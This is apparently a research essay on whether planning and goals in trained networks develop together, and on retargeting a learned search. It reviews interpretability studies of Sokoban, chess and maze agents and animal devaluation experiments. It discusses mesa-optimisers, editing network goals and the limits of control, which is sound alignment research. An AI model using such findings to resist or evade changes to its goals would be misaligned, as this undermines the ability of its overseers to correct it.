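The goals a base model appears to have depend on whose text it is continuing. *Is Interpretability All We Need?*, a short forum post, describes a language model as a simulator of the processes that produce text, which are usually humanlike agents. Post-training makes some of these agents more likely to appear, but the right prompt can still produce others. For example, a request for help with a superhero comic should produce a supervillain. The post offers an interpretation without measurements, but it explains how a model could pursue many goals in different texts without having one of its own.

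Training on the drivers' logbooks could in principle produce three kinds of network. A network with no goal would be like the route-finder that returns nothing until someone enters an address. A network with many characters would invent a driver whenever the logbook didn't specify one, then continue the trip to that driver's destination. A network with a weak default would also follow the driver, but its trips would end at the harbour more often than the real drivers' trips did, whatever the logbook said at the start.

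A base model can't quite be the first kind, because it always produces some continuation. Pretraining should push it toward the second, because the loss penalises any preference that the training texts don't reflect. Suppose 30% of the drivers in those texts turn toward the harbour at a junction. A network that gives this turn a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. If a preference for the harbour raises the probability to 0.5, the average loss rises to 0.69, and training will tend to remove the preference. This penalty is a stronger reason to expect a goal-free stage than the absence of reward is.

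The argument applies only to texts like those in the training data, and a network might show a preference in unfamiliar situations where training never corrected it. The argument is also limited because human writers share many wishes. Nearly every driver wants to avoid a crash, so a network that predicts drivers perfectly will avoid crashes in nearly every trip it writes. This preference holds across many situations and could reasonably count as a weak default, even though the network learned it entirely from people.

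A model's default behaviour can also come from how people select its outputs. Suppose a network predicts that 30% of drivers will go to the harbour and fewer will go to any other destination. If people always take the most likely continuation, they will get the harbour every time. This apparent preference may disappear if they sample according to the predicted probabilities instead.

To find out whether a base model has preferences of its own, researchers would need to offer it the same choices in many kinds of text and compare its answers with what the writers of such texts choose. Repeating the test on checkpoints from post-training would show when a preference became stronger and whether it survived changes of character and wording. A survey of a finished assistant can't show whether the base model had preferences, since the assistant's could have come from pretraining or post-training.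 The studies of rhyme and reasoning don't show this either, because they measure how well models reach a given target, not which target they favour when none is given.

A network with no goal would suit a retargeting plan best, because researchers would only have to supply a target. If a network simulates many characters, researchers could look for where it represents the current character's aim and replace that aim with their own target, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with a single word. But another character with a different aim might enter the text. In Wentworth's terms, the network's outermost call is to continue the text plausibly, and the character's aim is only a subproblem of that call. Researchers would therefore have to control the aim in every context or change the outermost call itself.

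Changing a character's goal might also fail to make the network use its full skill in pursuing the new one. A network that predicts drivers accurately will describe wrong turns when it continues the logbook of a tourist without a map. If it plans routes best only when it continues the logbook of an experienced driver, researchers would have to choose the character's competence as well as its destination.

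A weak default would cause less trouble for Wentworth's repeated retargeting, because the surrounding text can already override it. It would be a bigger problem for Ruthenis's surgery, which deletes the proto-values but needs the network's knowledge of what people want in order to locate human values. In a pretrained network, the wish to avoid a crash may be part of that knowledge, so Ruthenis could not simply delete it.

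The best time to retarget a language model is also unclear. Its own preferences are probably weakest before reinforcement learning, but so is its planning. Afterwards it plans more reliably, but the rewards that improved its planning may also have turned one simulated character's aims into a goal that the model pursues in most situations.

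## What networks trained on games show about planning and targets

Networks that play simple games are small enough for researchers to examine their internals. Researchers can also save checkpoints throughout training, and they know exactly what earned reward. This makes games a good place to look for a goal-free stage, although a network that plays one game has far fewer possible goals than a language model does.

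### The checkpoint test

Researchers could determine whether planning ability and goals develop together or one after the other by testing at every checkpoint whether the network plans, whether its planning still works after they swap its target, and what it pursues when two possible targets conflict.

To show that a network plans and doesn't just play well, researchers would have to read a plan from its internal activity, change that plan, and find that its actions change accordingly.

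Swapping the target tests whether the search can be separated from it. In the harbour town, researchers would edit the vehicle's network to aim for the church, then compare its church trips with harbour trips of the same difficulty. They would also close a road near the church to rule out a stored habit of driving there. If the swap fails, the search may depend on its old target, or the researchers may have edited the wrong part of the network.

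The crane has always stood at the harbour. To test which of the two the network favours when nobody gives it a target, researchers would move the crane across town and see where the vehicle goes. At early checkpoints, both the crane and the harbour need to be in plain view. Otherwise a vehicle that is drawn to the harbour but can't find it will seem to have no preference.

If planning develops before goals, there should be a stage when the network plans about equally well for old and new targets but chooses inconsistently when they conflict. If goals come first, the network should choose consistently at checkpoints where it can't yet plan. If the two develop together, both should strengthen over the same part of training. No study appears to have taken all three measurements throughout the training of one network. The closest studies tracked one measurement through training or took two on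 a finished network.

### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a marked square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on levels with four boxes without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. Before each move, the network passed the board through three layers three times, and it kept a memory from one move to the next. It solved 80% of the test levels after 20 million steps of training and 99% after a billion. The best of the networks with built-in planning machinery reached 84%.

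Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from little data and perform better with more computation time, and their network did all of this. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 4.7% gain from six extra computation steps. These results are only behavioural evidence for the planning part of the checkpoint test.

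Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of the same design. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. The probes could also predict that either move would never happen. They were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board alone. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares.

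The network builds these routes over several rounds of computation, extending several at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. It sometimes abandons an obvious route that turns out to be blocked. To check whether this was search, Bush and colleagues built levels with one box next to a marked square at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and marked square at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its square sealed the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the network solved at least half the levels without extra computation. At 14 squares, it needed three extra steps of computation to do the same, as one would expect if it were extending a route back from the far end.

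They then changed the network's plans by editing its activity. In 200 levels, the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and the unedited network took the short one. The researchers edited the activity so that the squares on the short path read as "never" and the first square of the long path read as part of the plan. The network then took the long path in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size worked about 30% of the time. In 200 other levels, the same method made the network push a box the long way round in 56 to 81% of attempts, compared with 4 to 32% for random edits. Editing the plan also let the network solve corridor levels that it always failed without extra time.

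Bush and colleagues also tracked planning early in training. They saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million steps. At each checkpoint, they retrained the probes and counted how many of 1,000 levels the network could solve only with extra thinking time. The plans became readable early, and the benefit from thinking time appeared over the same period. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network no longer needed the extra time on those.

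Neither group swapped the target or set up a conflict at any checkpoint, so it is still unknown whether planning or goals developed first. Simple pulls toward targets plausibly came first, because the network earns a point each time it puts a box on a marked square, and it can do that without a plan when the two are side by side. If a checkpoint reliably made such pushes but could not yet represent a route, that would fit shard theory. The same levels would work for the test, because a one-push choice between a marked square and an unmarked one is easy enough for a network early in training.

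### Whether the aim is part of the Sokoban circuit

The fully trained network plans toward the same target in a wide range of levels. When Bush and colleagues gave it levels with no player, where it could not affect anything, it still formed routes linking boxes to marked squares. It did the same with five or six boxes instead of four. When they added a wall across its planned route, it found another. It was less consistent about using a shortcut that opened when they removed a wall, and in some levels without a player it formed a plan and later lost it, for reasons they could not explain. Within Sokoban, getting boxes onto marked squares meets this report's definition of a goal.

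Changing that goal was much harder than changing a route. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to predict the direction of each box and another to predict which marked square the network would fill next. Using the direction probe to edit the network's activity changed its action as intended in 49% of cases. Because the network does not make some ruinous pushes even when edited, they also counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. Editing with the next-square probe worked in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by the looser measure. Even a successful edit to a route usually lasted only while the researchers kept applying it. Once they stopped, the network generally formed a better plan and followed it.

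The difference between a plan and a target matters for retargeting. Changing a plan changes only one step on the way to an outcome, and a competent planner that still has the old target will find another way to reach it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced how the network builds a plan. Its memory contains 96 channels, each a grid laid over the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, high activity at a square generally means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. When they erased the values the path channels carried over from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

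Suppose a box stands five squares to the left of a marked square. One set of weights detects the two objects and starts activity beside each of them in a channel for "right". Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy this activity one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the marked square, until the two pieces meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the route, erasing the last few steps so that a different route can emerge. If two directions are active at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

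The extension kernels work on boards much larger than those the network trained on. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels' strength by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they trained separately.

They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and they regard activity in the path channels as the network's own measure of value. This measure differs from the training reward. The network loses 0.1 points for each move in training, but a long route does not produce weaker activity than a short one. The network tends to choose short routes because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

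A year earlier, most of the same researchers had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the usual sense of generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value. They had found no score attached to whole plans, and the time the network needed did not match the number of positions A* would explore. The circuit may explain why, since it settles conflicts one square at a time and so may have no complete plans to rank.

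Only some parts of this circuit encode the aim. The extension kernels lengthen a route from wherever activity begins, so they don't make it end at a marked square. Routes end at marked squares because of the weights that start routes there and the signals that stop them there. In principle, researchers could make the backward routes start from another kind of square without changing the extension kernels, but nobody has reported doing this. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025), an account of preliminary research inspired by Wentworth's proposal, calls retargeting infeasible in the Sokoban environment.

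Such an edit would also work for only a narrow range of targets. The network's plans consist mainly of pushes, so it might learn to deliver boxes to a different kind of square. But walking to the far corner without touching a box would depend on the channels for the player's own path, which Bush and colleagues suspect the network plans by a different mechanism. This search therefore looks only partly separable, much like Stockfish's.

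These findings do not show how the circuit developed. Comparing its weights across training checkpoints might, because that would show whether the network started routes at marked squares before it could extend them. If it could extend routes in general first, then something close to a search existed before the goal that now directs it.

### Look-ahead in chess networks

Chess programs such as Leela Chess Zero combine a neural network with a tree search that programmers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines the network without the search. It reports that in certain positions the network has learned to look ahead to future moves, rather than relying only on patterns in the current position, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

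In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, as one would expect if planning developed unevenly through experience. But it uses similar internal mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves, which suggests that its method is somewhat general.

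A network that looks ahead may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that priors learned in training can override look-ahead in a chess network. In Ruthenis's model, heuristics can likewise override the search they direct.

These studies bear on the planning part of the checkpoint test, but the network was rewarded only for winning. They would need checkpoints and a second objective, such as losing as quickly as possible, to show whether planning ability and goals develop together or one after the other, or whether the two can be separated.

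### Redirecting a maze network

In 2023, Turner and several colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, heading for that corner no longer reliably led to it. The network reached the cheese in about 69% of these mazes and often headed for the corner instead.

The researchers found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. They could redirect the network in predictable ways, without further training, by changing the activity in these channels by hand or by combining activity from different inputs. Turner said the broad pattern held for networks trained with the cheese confined to regions from 2 × 2 to 15 × 15 squares. Their control was incomplete because the tendency to go to the corner remained. Even the network trained on the largest region sometimes went there.

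Turner reads this as support for shard theory. On his account, the network has several goals that become active in different contexts, and its reward history predicts which will be active in a given maze. These goals consist of smaller circuits that researchers can influence separately, since editing different channels has different effects. He thinks this describes the network better than a single fixed objective does.

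One critic objected that the network was too weak to test the theory. The critic expected DreamerV3, a stronger learning method that trains a world model alongside the network that acts, to produce something closer to a pure maximiser of reward. The critic was willing to bet at even odds that a medium or larger version would reach the cheese in more than 90% of unfamiliar mazes. Turner replied that the existing network already found the cheese in nearly every training maze and was at least four times as large as the task required. A colleague had also retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. Turner would not have been surprised if DreamerV3 did somewhat better than 69%, but more than 90% would have surprised him a little.

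Turner's reply addresses the network's size and skill, but it doesn't settle whether planning ability and goals develop together or one after the other. The network was not shown to plan, and Turner thought explicit search was basically ruled out for this architecture because it would be so awkward to represent. An edit that redirects such a network changes what attracts it, but doesn't show whether a planner could still plan after the same edit. The Sokoban work gives some reason to doubt Turner's view of the architecture, because Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a deep image-processing network without the memory and repeated computation of their main network.

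A later maze study used more targets. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. Without the locks, it could have gone straight to the gem or any of the keys, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

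The researcher could change this choice by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 in a late layer sent the network to the green key first in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. In the earliest layer, such a shift could send it to the gem in half of the trials. The network mostly still navigated successfully, but it more often collected nothing when the shifts were large.

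These edits may work by making the network behave as though it had reached a later stage of the game. Strongly negative activity marks the regions it still has to visit, and this activity weakens as it collects each object. Raising all the activity therefore makes it resemble the activity after the network has collected the blue key. In another experiment, setting activity to zero in three arms of a maze made the network go to the fourth arm every time. It avoided the other three whatever they contained, so the edit acted on places rather than on the keys themselves.

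The study covers both the conflict and the swap, but only among targets that training had rewarded. It does not establish that the network works out the consequences of a move before making it. The researcher saved 60 checkpoints over roughly 800 million steps of training and drew most of the results from one. The negative activity also appeared at other checkpoints, though the roles of individual channels changed. Repeating the conflict test at all 60 checkpoints would show when the preference for blue developed.

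### An agent with many tasks and no general planner

Wentworth's argument from variety suggests that an agent facing many different problems is more likely to develop a general search. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* looked for one in Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for many achievements, which often depend on one another. For example, it needs wood to make a crafting table and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. The researcher trained a transformer with about 5 million weights for a billion steps, expecting the game to encourage reasoning that could be used for different goals.

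Probes could accurately predict the agent's next achievement, or the next item it would gather or make. But probes given only the game's current state were just as accurate, because the situation often makes the next sensible action obvious. The results therefore gave no evidence that the agent represented a goal beyond what was visible. When the researcher used the probes to edit the agent's internal activity, the agent did not pursue a different goal.

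Editing weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a single new reward, such as for killing cows or making torches, and then transferred only the weights that had changed most to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped with those for hunting skeletons, and transferring the weights for two tasks at once generally made the agent pursue both.

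The researcher interprets this as evidence of "goal-conditioned reflexes" and compares the edits to strengthening particular shards. Each set of weights came from a task on which a copy had trained, so the method could not aim the agent at an arbitrary outcome. This is only weak evidence against the idea that varied rewards alone produce a general planner, because the agent was small and a planner could represent its target in a form that simple probes miss. The researcher attempted the swap on an already trained agent and did not demonstrate that it planned, so the study can't show what happens to a planner when its target changes.

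### Following goals through training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents' goals. They trained agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. Some agents were then trained to reach a different object in a second stage. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Afterwards, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The 276 pairs of objects, each tested in 100 mazes, included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to seek.

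To find out whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing *A* over *B* as

*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*score*(*A*) − *score*(*B*))))

If object *A* scores one point more than *B*, and *B* one point more than *C*, the agent should choose *A* over *B* in 73% of mazes and *A* over *C* in 88%. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since each agent had seen only one rewarded object at a time.

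Agents continued to value features of their first object after training on a second, even when the second object did not share them. If both objects were red, the agents valued red more strongly and the second object's new shape less than they otherwise would have. Training on the same objects in reverse order could therefore produce different preferences. Brown and Young also trained agents with distracting objects in the maze, bringing the total to 298, and built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history.

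These results support one assumption in Turner's diamond story, that early rewards influence what a network learns from later ones. They also show that after only a few million steps, small agents can have preferences that extend to many unfamiliar situations. But Brown and Young did not measure whether the agents planned, so the agents may have acquired goals before planning, alongside it, or without ever learning to plan.

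Their method could be combined with the Sokoban work by marking some squares red and others blue. In one version of the game, only red squares would earn a reward. In another, a signal at the start of each level would show which colour earned the reward, so that neither colour was always the final target. Researchers could then read the network's plans at every checkpoint, test it with both colours present and no signal, and try to redirect its routes from one colour to the other. If a goal-free stage exists in such networks, it should be more likely to appear in the second version.

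Research on how networks change during training may help researchers choose which checkpoints to examine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes developmental interpretability as the study of how a network's abilities form, including what stages come before a particular mechanism. One of its tools is the local learning coefficient, a measure of a network's effective complexity that can distinguish two networks with the same loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies it to agents in a simple grid world. The agents' behaviour developed in stages, becoming more complex as their regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) fell. A sudden rise in complexity could mark a checkpoint worth testing, but it might come from either a new planner or a new set of heuristics.

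## The order of goals and planning in animals and children

Shard theory started as an account of how people come to want things, so it should fit what psychologists have observed in animals and children. It predicts that reward first builds responses without foresight, and that planning develops from them. Psychologists can test whether a learned action involves foresight by making its outcome unattractive and seeing whether the animal stops taking it.

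Animals, unlike untrained networks, have goals from birth. A rat feels hunger before it has seen a lever or a maze, and hunger counts as a goal because it affects what the animal does in many situations. Even in shard theory, a newborn baby has reflexes and a liking for sugar. Experiments on animals and infants therefore can't reveal a stage without goals, but they can show whether learned responses come before actions that depend on an expected outcome, and whether an animal can learn what it needs for planning without any reward.

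### The devaluation test

Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers sucrose pellets. It may press because it expects a pellet and wants one, which psychologists call goal-directed action. Or it may press out of habit, without expecting anything, because earlier pellets strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. Shard theory starts from heuristics of this kind.

To tell the two apart, experimenters make the pellets unattractive in a separate phase, when the rat gets them without pressing. They either let the rat eat until it is full or inject it with lithium chloride after it eats to make it feel sick. Then they give it the lever again, but no pellets. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, explains that if the pellets still came, a rat acting purely from habit could press, get a pellet it now dislikes, and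 learn to stop.

The test delivers no pellets, so the rat can't learn during it that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If it presses less than rats that still like the pellets, it must be combining its memory that pressing brings pellets with its new dislike of them, which is planning, though only one step ahead.

Continued pressing is harder to interpret, because the rat may never have learned to dislike the pellets. Experimenters check this with another test in which pressing earns pellets again. Rats that dislike the pellets should then press less, even if they had been pressing out of habit.

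### Rats that act on outcomes before they form habits

In an experiment Adams published in 1982, described by Nelson, rats pressed a lever to earn either 100 or 500 pellets. Adams then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets and tested the rats without delivering any. Among the rats that had earned 100 pellets, those with the aversion pressed significantly less than those without it. Among the rats that had earned 500, those with the aversion pressed about as much as the others. When the pellets returned, the rats with the aversion in both groups pressed less, so those that had earned 500 had acquired the aversion but had not acted on it during the test without pellets.

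Dickinson and others found the same pattern in 1998 with a different test. Pressing one lever delayed a sugar solution that would otherwise have arrived anyway. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on the lever pressed it less, while rats that had earned 360 kept pressing. Results like these support Dickinson's 1985 theory that knowledge of outcomes controls an action early in training and habit gradually takes over.

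Adams's result shows that an animal that can already plan will do so in a new task and later form a habit. This looks like the reverse of the order in shard theory, but it is only the order in which a grown rat learns one task. The result doesn't show whether planning or heuristics came first in the rat's life, because the rat may have learned to plan while moving around and finding food, before it first met a lever. The last step of Ruthenis's surgery, in which the search builds new heuristics, relies on a similar shift from planning to habit.

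Long training also doesn't always produce habits. Nelson notes that Colwill and Rescorla found rats still sensitive to devaluation after long training when each rat had learned several actions for different rewards. Habits form more readily when a reward becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, trained rats on schedules based on the number of presses and found that the outcome seemed to control their behavior more with practice. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol were still sensitive to its value after at least 100 sessions.

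A habit doesn't erase the ability to act on outcomes. Nelson found that well-trained rats became sensitive to the value of the food again when the schedule or size of the reward changed. Experiments on brain damage suggest that habits and outcome-based actions depend on different regions. Rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, still acted on the outcome after training that normally produces a habit. Damage to the rear of the inner part made rats' pressing habitual.

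The second kind of damage resembles disabling a network's planner. The rats could still press, but they no longer took the result of pressing into account. Ruthenis expects this outcome from a system with a distinct search, and it is less likely under Foster's single net of connections. The evidence is limited because these experiments tested one-step plans for food, and because evolution may have separated two systems that training would leave mixed.

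### The first days of learning

If heuristics come first even within a single task, rats should be insensitive to devaluation at the start of training, before the stage that Adams observed. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) found something like this in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*. They trained rats on a lever that delivered food pellets about once a minute and tested them after 2, 8, 16 and 31 daily sessions. Eating their fill of the pellets beforehand made the rats press less after 16 sessions, but not after 2, 8 or 31. The insensitivity after 31 sessions is what we should see in rats that have formed a habit.

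The early insensitivity was different from habit. When Iguchi and colleagues offered the usual lever alongside one that had never produced food, rats with 2 sessions of training showed no reliable preference, while rats with 31 sessions strongly preferred the usual lever. Iguchi and colleagues suggest that the less trained rats were exploring. A rat that presses any lever it finds may not yet know which one brings food, in which case it has neither a plan nor a rule about the usual lever.

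These rats also already had some experience, having earned roughly 180 pellets in preparatory sessions, more than Adams's less trained group earned altogether. Iguchi and colleagues note that their strain may learn slowly and that other researchers have found sensitivity much sooner. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, for example, rats showed it after one session of the main training. A stage without foresight therefore seems possible at the start of a task, but it doesn't appear reliably.

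### Overtraining in people

If habits regularly replace planning, long practice should make people insensitive to outcomes too. Tricomi and others (2009) found this in an experiment with 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce the same effect, including two close replications.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
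|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to prevent a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing pedals to prevent a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 day | 3 days |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day | 3 days |

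Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to the outcome in any of the five experiments. In the shock task, for example, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told people this wrist was now safe. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, while responses to the other signal fell by 2%. In the New York replication, people with three days of practice had pressed the keys an average of 8,642 times, compared with 1,897 for those with one day. Both groups still pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of.

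Researchers have since proposed several explanations. One, from *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), is that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits, because people who still want the outcome have a reason to continue. A different test also failed to reveal habits. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) reversed the relation between response and reward, so that responding prevented the reward.

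People may form habits in these experiments but override them when they have time to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switched between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice were more biased toward the practised responses when they answered in about 0.5 to 1 second, but the bias had largely disappeared when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. Practice outside the laboratory may be better at producing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game that produced habits with longer training, although the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed despite more training and rewards.

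The effect of response time suggests that habits and planning are active together in adults. They may even cooperate on a single decision. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes a model called plan-until-habit, in which a person works out an action's consequences for a few steps and then judges what lies beyond using stored values from past experience. If people plan this way, it would be hard to redirect their planning to a new final goal, because the stored values would still reflect the old one. Shah raised the same problem about the shortcuts in a powerful AI's search.

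### Rats that learned a maze before they found food

An experiment that Tolman and Honzik published in 1930 bears more directly on whether planning needs reward. Rats ran through a maze once a day. Some found food at the end every day, some never did, and a third group found it only from day 11. All three groups were hungry, according to Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*. The rats that always found food made fewer errors each day, while those that never did wandered and made many. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group performed as well as the rats that had eaten there every day.

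Tolman concluded that these rats had already formed a mental map of the maze but had no use for it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning. If reward had to strengthen the correct turn at each junction separately, one meal should not have improved the rats' performance as much as eleven meals would. The result therefore supports the idea that animals can build a world model from experience alone, which is also the aim of reward-free training in machines.

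Shard theory already accepts this. But in the juice story, the baby needs repeated rewards to learn to use each prediction, while Tolman and Honzik's rats seem to have needed much less reward. They apparently had some routine that could use a whole map as soon as they learned where the food was. The rats were not newborn, so the experiment doesn't show when they acquired that routine.

The experiment is also only weak evidence that search can come before a goal. The rats already wanted food while they were learning the maze's layout, and only later learned where in the maze to find it. Even the rats that were not fed in the maze may have had some reward, if they found exploring satisfying or were relieved to leave.

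Later recordings from rats' brains come closer to showing the search itself. Place cells in the hippocampus are active when a rat is in a particular location. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe findings that when a rat pauses at a choice point, this activity sweeps forward along the paths the rat could take, and that the sweeps correspond closely to where it goes next. Some theorists think the sweeps are simulations of the future that the rat uses to plan.

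Even a clear recording of a rat planning would not show how general its search is. An experimenter can type any address into a route-finder, but can give a rat a target only by using something the rat wants or fears. Experiments can move the food or replace it with water, but they can't test whether the rat could plan equally well for an outcome that none of its drives favours.

### What children can do at different ages

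Infants seem able to predict the effects of their actions after about nine months, according to *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*. Psychologists use a version of the devaluation test to find out whether infants can also act to bring about an effect they have in mind. They teach an infant two actions with different effects, make one effect less attractive, and then let the infant choose between the actions while neither produces its effect. If the infant chooses the action that used to produce the more attractive effect, this suggests that the infant has a goal and knows how to reach it.

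An infant might fail this test because it prefers neither effect or because it can't connect its preference to an action. Experimenters could tell which is true by also showing the infant both effects and recording which one it prefers. If infants showed a clear preference at an age when they still chose actions at random, they would have wanted an effect before they could plan for it. Passing the main test shows only that infants have both the preference and the ability to plan by that age.

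Studies of older children usually compare model-free and model-based learning. A model-free learner repeats whatever worked before, while a model-based learner uses its knowledge of what leads to what. *Developmental Changes in Learning* gives the example of someone who has eaten too much chocolate cake for a week. A model-based learner can expect to dislike chocolate ice cream, but a model-free learner learns this only after the ice cream has disappointed it several times.

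The standard measure is the two-step task. A player chooses between two pictures, and each usually leads to a different second screen, where another choice may win a coin. *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* describes a version in which the usual screen follows 70% of the time. Suppose the left picture usually leads to an orange screen and the right one to a blue screen. A player chooses left, lands on blue, and wins. A model-free player becomes more likely to choose left again, because a win followed that choice. A model-based player becomes more likely to choose right, because the right picture leads to blue 70% of the time and the left one only 30%.

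*The connecting brain in context*, a review of adolescent development, describes a shift from model-free toward model-based choice between childhood and adulthood. This shift fits the order in shard theory better than the lever experiments do, because it concerns how planning develops over years rather than how an animal learns a single task. Children want food, toys and company long before they make choices the way adults do.

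The task is an uncertain measure of planning, though. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that sophisticated model-free learning can produce choices that look model-based, and that a person who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can look model-free. A child who has misunderstood the instructions might therefore seem unable to plan. *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension* cites evidence that model-based choice predicts whether people can control their habits in a devaluation test. The phone-game study found no such link and instead associated model-free learning with goal-directed behaviour.

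Model-free choice may therefore not measure habit. *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* describes the evidence linking the two as limited. It also argues that habits continue to develop through adolescence. If so, habits and planning could be developing over the same years, and the change in children's choices doesn't mean that they begin with a full set of habits and add planning later.

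Evolution also explains part of the order in children, because it supplies hunger, fear and an interest in other people before any learning starts. The closest machine equivalent is an agent that trains on reward from its first step, such as the network that learned to play Sokoban. A language model has nothing like hunger during pretraining, so it could learn to plan before it has a goal, even if no child ever does.

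## What retargeting can still do if planning and goals grow together

If planning and goals grow together, no checkpoint will have a capable search without goals, so engineers can't supply the system's first goal. They may still be able to replace it, but that depends mainly on whether the search is separable. Each of the four histories of the route-finder therefore calls for a different plan.

### What each history leaves of the plan

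An engineer can still redirect the program that first learned to reach any address and then settled on the harbour. This is easier during the goal-free stage, before the program has built habits around harbour trips.

If shortcuts for reaching the harbour have replaced the program's general method, a developer who kept checkpoints could go back to one from before the shortcuts took over, set a new destination and resume training. This discards all the training since that checkpoint. New shortcuts will also form around the new destination, so changing it again would mean losing as much training as the first time.

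If planning and goals grow together, retargeting is most promising for the program that practised only on harbour trips but stores its destination in a single variable. An engineer can edit that variable, but the new goal has to displace goals that already shape the program's behaviour. In *Value Formation*, heuristics set problems for the search, bias it and override its results, and all three could continue after the edit. The vehicle might plan a route to the church and still turn toward the harbour because a heuristic overrides the plan. A heuristic that responds to the crane might write "harbour" back into the variable. The engineer therefore has to find both the target and everything that can change or override it.

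The program that runs its turning rules internally has no single place to edit its destination, and neither do its checkpoints, because each rule encodes a small part of the destination. Sending the program somewhere else means changing most of the rules, which amounts to training it again.

A real network may fall between these cases, as Stockfish and the Sokoban network seem to. Engineers could then retarget part of the search while other parts still served the old goal.

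### A worked example of partial retargeting

A hypothetical planner has 1,000,000 possible plans. Its proposer, which training has shaped around the old goal, sends 10 of them to a final step that chooses the one with the highest score. Engineers retarget only the final step, which is the situation that worried Shah.

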